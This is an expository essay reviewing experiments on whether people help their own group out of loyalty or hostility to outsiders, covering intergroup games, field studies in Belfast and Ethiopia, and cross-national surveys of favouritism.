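In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, two groups of three people compete for money. Each player decides how many of their tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool earns money for everyone in the player's group and takes the same amount from everyone in the other group. The player would earn more by keeping the token, so contributing is a bit like volunteering to fight.

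Players in this game can't help their own group without harming the other, so a contribution may come from loyalty or hostility. In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) therefore added a peaceful pool, which benefits the player's group just as much but does not affect the other group. The table gives typical payoffs for one token.

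| What the player does with the token | Player | Each of two fellow members | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the peaceful pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmful pool | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose one player is loyal, with α = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, and another is hostile, with α = 0.2 and γ = −0.3. If they count everyone's payoffs, a token in the harmful pool is worth 1 + 2α − 3γ. This is 2.3 for both players, more than the 2 they get from keeping the token, so in the original game both contribute and their behaviour looks identical. A token in the peaceful pool is worth 1 + 2α, which is 2.6 to the loyal player and 1.4 to the hostile one. When that pool is available, the loyal player switches to it and stops harming outsiders, while the hostile player keeps contributing to the harmful pool.

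Most people behaved like the loyal player. Halevy and colleagues found that players gave almost exclusively to the peaceful pool when they had the choice. Groups whose members could talk before playing gave more to the peaceful pool but no more to the harmful one. Better coordination among members therefore did not hurt outsiders when the group had a harmless way to cooperate. Real groups do not always have one, for example when they want land that other people already live on.

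*Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* (Böhm, 2016) suggests comparing how much people give to the two pools. Those who give more to the harmful pool probably dislike the other group, those who give equally to both are indifferent to it, and those who give more to the peaceful pool wish it some good. A group's average can still hide a hostile minority.

People may also show dislike of another group by refusing to help it. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied football fans and supporters of political parties. Participants acted on hostility more when they could withhold help from the other group than when they had to actively harm it, especially when the enmity between the groups was strong.

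### Victims who cannot hit back

In Halevy and colleagues' game, each group can harm the other. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (*Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, 2015) suspected that players held back partly because they feared retaliation. They designed a game in which one group could harm another that could not respond, so their experiment is unusually relevant to defenceless outsiders.

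The researchers gave each of 48 players in Lausanne 30 units of money in each of six rounds. Players could keep the money or put it into any of three projects. Projects A and B doubled a contribution and shared the result equally among the player's group of three, but in project B the extra money came from the victims. Project C took one unit from the victims for every unit a player put in, and benefited nobody.

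On average, players put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the money they did not keep went to projects that harmed the victims, although project A would have helped their own group just as much. Of the 33 players who used project B, 17 said they wanted to harm the other group, and 12 of these also mentioned the benefit to their own group. A few others said they did not care which of the two projects they used.

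By Böhm's test, the average player still had some goodwill toward the victims, but many more people harmed outsiders than in Halevy and colleagues' experiment. Fear of retaliation is a plausible explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody has shown that fear alone was responsible.

Total contributions to the three projects were 21 per cent higher than in groups that could only use project A. Over the whole game this difference could have been due to chance, but it was clearer in the last three rounds, when cooperation in the other groups was collapsing. The opportunity to harm outsiders may therefore have helped members keep cooperating, even though it did not increase what their group could earn. This result, from students who had been in their groups for less than an hour, gives some support to the idea that hostility sustains cohesion.

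### Generosity and bias in the same person

Researchers have often measured bias by comparing what people give to a member of their own group with what they give to an outsider. This works badly for selfish people, because someone who gives nothing to either looks impartial. Böhm and colleagues avoided the problem by using two sets of six choices. The first measured generosity by having people divide money between themselves and another person. The second measured bias by fixing their own payment and having them divide money between a member of their group and an outsider.

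They used these measures in five studies with 1,121 people. A positive correlation in the table means that more generous people were less biased.

| People | Groups | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students | Engineering and business faculties | 156 | 0.54, then 0.43 two weeks later |
| German football fans | Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 | 193 | 0.46 |
| American party supporters | Democrats and Republicans | 425 | 0.54 |
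| Nyangatom men in Ethiopia | Nyangatom and a hostile neighbouring people | 111 | −0.01 |
| American adults | The pairs of groups that each person thought most and least in conflict | 236 | 0.50 for most, 0.62 for least |

The student study mainly tested the measures. Scores were fairly stable over two weeks, and students who placed a high value on fairness and sincerity were less biased. Across all five studies, about 94 per cent of people's scores on the bias measure showed either impartiality or a mild preference for their own group, combined with ordinary selfishness or generosity. Strong hostility was rare, even though the researchers had looked for rivals.

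A correlation near 0.5 is encouraging for outsiders because it means that kindness to one person and fairness between groups tend to occur together, as the extension premise implies. But the correlation was absent among the Nyangatom, the only people in these studies engaged in a deadly conflict. Nearly all of them favoured their own people to a similar degree, so there was little variation in bias for generosity to correlate with.

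The football fans also played the original intergroup prisoner's dilemma, with ten tokens each. Fans who were more biased gave more to the harmful pool. Among fans with the same bias, those who were more generous also gave more to it. This fits the earlier example of the raider who joined in because he valued his comrades' share.

The American party supporters played the version with a peaceful pool. The researchers' estimates suggest that a player who scores 10 points higher than another on the generosity scale will usually be about 5 points less biased. This follows from a correlation of 0.5 if generosity and bias scores vary by similar amounts.

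| Extra tokens from the more generous player | Fans, harmful pool | Americans, harmful pool | Americans, peaceful pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| If both players are equally biased | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If the more generous player is also 5 points less biased | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

In the football game, the more generous fan still does more harm, despite being less biased. In the American game, the effects of greater generosity and lower bias nearly cancel out in the harmful pool, and most of the extra generosity goes to the peaceful one. The peaceful alternative probably explains much of the difference between the games, but different people played each one. Generosity and bias, together with age and sex, explained only 12 per cent of the differences in what fans contributed, and 4 per cent of the differences in what Americans gave to the harmful pool. The fans' generosity score came from choices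 about an unknown person, not a fellow fan, though the American study found that this made no difference.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that more generous participants discriminated more between their own team and the other one. They put 1,850 people into artificial teams and asked them to choose between earning more themselves and giving more to someone else. Selfish participants mostly took the money whoever the other person was, so they had little opportunity to discriminate. Someone who gives 4 to members of their own team and 3 to outsiders looks more biased than someone who gives 0 to everyone, but treats outsiders better.

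### Living close to a conflict

Choi and Bowles's simulation of war suggests that conflict should make people both more generous to their own group and more hostile to others. Böhm and colleagues tested this among the Nyangatom, herders who live near Ethiopia's borders with Kenya and South Sudan. In the border area, where cattle raids are frequent, 54 per cent of the men had taken part in a raid or battle in the previous six months, compared with 16 per cent in the interior, several days' walk away. Men at the border were moderately more generous toward an unknown Nyangatom than men in the interior were, but no more biased against a hostile group. Men in the interior may have felt just as strongly about the conflict, since most Nyangatom have had a relative killed or injured in fighting.

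In the last of the five studies, each American participant considered five pairs of groups: men and women, meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights. The researchers then measured each person's generosity and bias for the pairs they thought most and least in conflict. People were slightly more biased in the high-conflict pair but equally generous in both. The same person can therefore be fairly impartial toward one group of outsiders and not toward another, which makes it risky to assign a single γ to a person, let alone to a civilisation.

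*Cooperation and conflict* (Silva and Mace, 2014) reports an experiment in Belfast, Northern Ireland, whose participants did not know they were in one. Silva and Mace paid residents £5 for answering a questionnaire and then offered them a chance to donate it. Some could give to a local Catholic primary school, some to a Protestant one and some to Save the Children. About 76 per cent of those offered a school of their own side donated, compared with 52 per cent of those offered one of the other side.

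The researchers also dropped 832 stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented Catholic, Protestant and cancer charities, and counted how many letters people posted. In both experiments, fear of the other side was associated with less help for that side, but not with more help for one's own.

| Help for the other side | Least threatened | Most threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that a person donates to its school | 64% | 20% |
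| Estimated chance that someone posts a letter to its charity | 70% | 30% |

People who already disliked the other side may have been more likely to feel threatened by it, so these figures do not establish that threats reduced giving. In December 2012, however, a council decision to fly the British flag less often set off months of riots. Silva and Mace had run the donation experiment in two of the affected neighbourhoods earlier that year, and they repeated it during and after the riots (*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, 2015).

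Giving of every kind fell during the violence. Donations to schools of the donor's own side fell by an estimated £1.23 out of £5, and recovered by about £1 afterwards. The estimate of the fall is imprecise because the researchers had only 49 donation decisions from before the riots, spread across three kinds of recipient. Still, both Belfast studies count against the idea that conflict reliably makes people more generous to their own side. Unlike Nyangatom herders, Belfast residents might not have expected a better-funded school to help them in the conflict.

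### How common favouritism is

Most experiments find that people favour their own group, but usually not by much. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperated more with their own group than with outsiders, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random participant paired with a fellow member will be more cooperative than one paired with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no favouritism. The researchers concluded that people were favouring their own group rather than trying to hurt the other.

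The difference was 0.42 when each player's earnings depended on what the others did, but only 0.19 when one person divided money. People may therefore favour members partly because they expect favours in return. The review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes an experiment with artificial groups in which favouritism disappeared once the people dividing the money knew their own pay was fixed. But expected favours cannot explain everything. The Nyangatom men's pay was also fixed in the bias test, and the recipients were not taking part in the study, yet almost all the men favoured their own people.

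Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested whether favouritism towards compatriots depends on the country. They asked 18,411 people to decide how much of ten units to give to a partner. The partner would receive double the amount given and could give in the same way. Some partners came from the same country, some from another, and some had no stated nationality. People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference was 0.22 standard deviations.

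The effectiveness of a country's government and the strength of its rule of law made no detectable difference to how much people favoured compatriots. This is evidence against the claim that good order at home makes citizens either more or less fair to foreigners. The amount people gave regardless of the recipient's nationality varied more between countries, from 34 per cent of their units in Japan to 49 per cent in Bolivia.

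Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, by contrast, found less favouritism in countries with more effective governments. But they studied only 20 countries and used five national characteristics to explain the differences, and two of their other results were the opposite of what they had predicted. Their teams were also artificial, so they did not measure attitudes to foreigners. The larger study is the better guide to how people treat other nationalities.

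Averages can hide differences in how people behave. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, a field experiment in a mentoring programme, found no favouritism on average toward people from the participant's own centre. About 68 per cent treated both groups alike, and the rest were evenly split between favouring their own centre and favouring the other. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, reanalysed the data from the 42 countries and found that 48 per cent of people gave more to compatriots, 32 per cent gave less, and 20 per cent gave the same. Some of the 32 per cent were probably inconsistent in their giving, but if everyone had varied their gifts at random, about as many people would have given less to compatriots as gave more.

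The same researchers also ran a contest in which people could pay to take someone else's money or to protect their own. Suppose each side has 10 units, the attacker spends 4 and the defender spends 3. The attacker takes the defender's remaining 7 and ends up with 13. The defender has nothing left, and the 7 units spent on the contest are wasted. Across 51 countries, people spent more on attack and defence against compatriots than against foreigners. British participants trusted compatriots more than foreigners in one game but attacked compatriots harder in another. People can therefore be loyal to fellow members and still treat them harshly, perhaps because fellow members are also their closest competitors for jobs, status and land.

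### Degrees of belonging

Some outsiders are culturally closer to a group than others. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) is a study of Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herders in northern Kenya, who sometimes share pastures and sometimes raid one another's cattle. Handley and Mathew asked the herders about 49 customs and calculated how much of the variation in answers lay between any two groups. This share was at most 6 per cent between clans of the same people and 9 to 22 per cent between different peoples.

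They also asked herders what someone should do in 16 situations where that person could help or harm a stranger from a named group. When the cultural difference between two groups rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance that a herder endorsed cooperation fell by almost half. Differences in customs about raiding mattered most.

Handley and Mathew attribute this to competition between cultures. Suppose one people forbids stealing cattle from anyone who shares its customs, while another forbids stealing only from relatives. The first will waste less on internal theft and should expand as the second shrinks. Over time, this competition should spread rules of cooperation to the edge of a culture, but it creates no particular reason to extend them to outsiders, who are left unprotected.

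The pattern has other possible explanations. Peoples who cooperate may come to share customs, rather than cooperating because they already share them. Cultural difference also rose almost exactly with distance, which makes their effects hard to separate, although distance was less closely related to customs about raiding. One exception was the Rendille, who are few and militarily weak, and who endorsed cooperation with the powerful Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan. They had a practical reason to stay on good terms with a stronger people, whatever their customs. According to *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, some bonobo groups may also tolerate each other despite a cultural difference in the prey they prefer.

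Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, examined intermediate groups more directly. They formed small groups from 376 people at two German universities. Members of a group attended the same university and the same online session, preferred the same painter out of two, and completed a short task together. Outsiders shared none of these things with them, and a "middle group" shared one or two.

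Each participant then distributed 60 coins in private, 30 in each half of the experiment. In every round they silently chose a cup, rolled a die and followed a rule for where to put the coin. Nobody could check the choice or the roll, so people could cheat for their own group. The table covers the second half, when these participants had three cups and honest players would average ten coins in each.

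| What the middle group shared | Coins for own group | Coins for middle group | Coins for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| University and painter | 11.8 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| University only | 12.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

People with two things in common with the participant received roughly their fair share, while people with only one fared no better than complete outsiders, with almost the same result whether they shared the painter or the university. This suggests that people make an exception for an outsider only when they have enough in common. But when the middle group shared the painter and the session instead of the university, its treatment was not clearly different from that of outsiders. The distinction also appeared only after participants had read the instructions a second time, so people's first impression of "us" and "them" may be simpler than the one they form later.

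### From small sums to civilisations

Most of these experiments used small amounts of money. The football fans decided how to use €10, but the researchers paid only 30 of the 193. In the study of 42 countries, the ten units were worth 25 minutes' wages, which most participants knew they would not receive. Romano, Sutter and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and found no more or less favouritism among them than among those who were unpaid. This suggests that using imaginary money did not distort the results, but the experiments provide little evidence about behaviour when the stakes are large. People may refuse to give up a farm to spare a stranger even if they would give up a euro, and willingness to take a stranger's euro may not extend to killing.

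The players also decided alone, whereas a civilisation acts through institutions. Suppose a third of a group's members would harm outsiders and the rest would not. If each member decides separately, about a third of the group's contributions will do harm. If they take a binding majority vote, none will. But if the hostile third controls a council that can tax everyone, all the money may go to the harmful pool, including money from members who would never have put it there. Better internal coordination can therefore make a group much kinder or much crueller than its average member, depending on who makes its decisions.

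Finally, the outsiders in these experiments were humans whose needs the players could easily understand. In Kenya, cultural distance reduced herders' willingness to help least when the stranger was a hungry woman or an injured man on his way to hospital. A Dortmund fan knows what €10 is worth to a Schalke fan, but might have no idea what would help or hurt a very different kind of creature.
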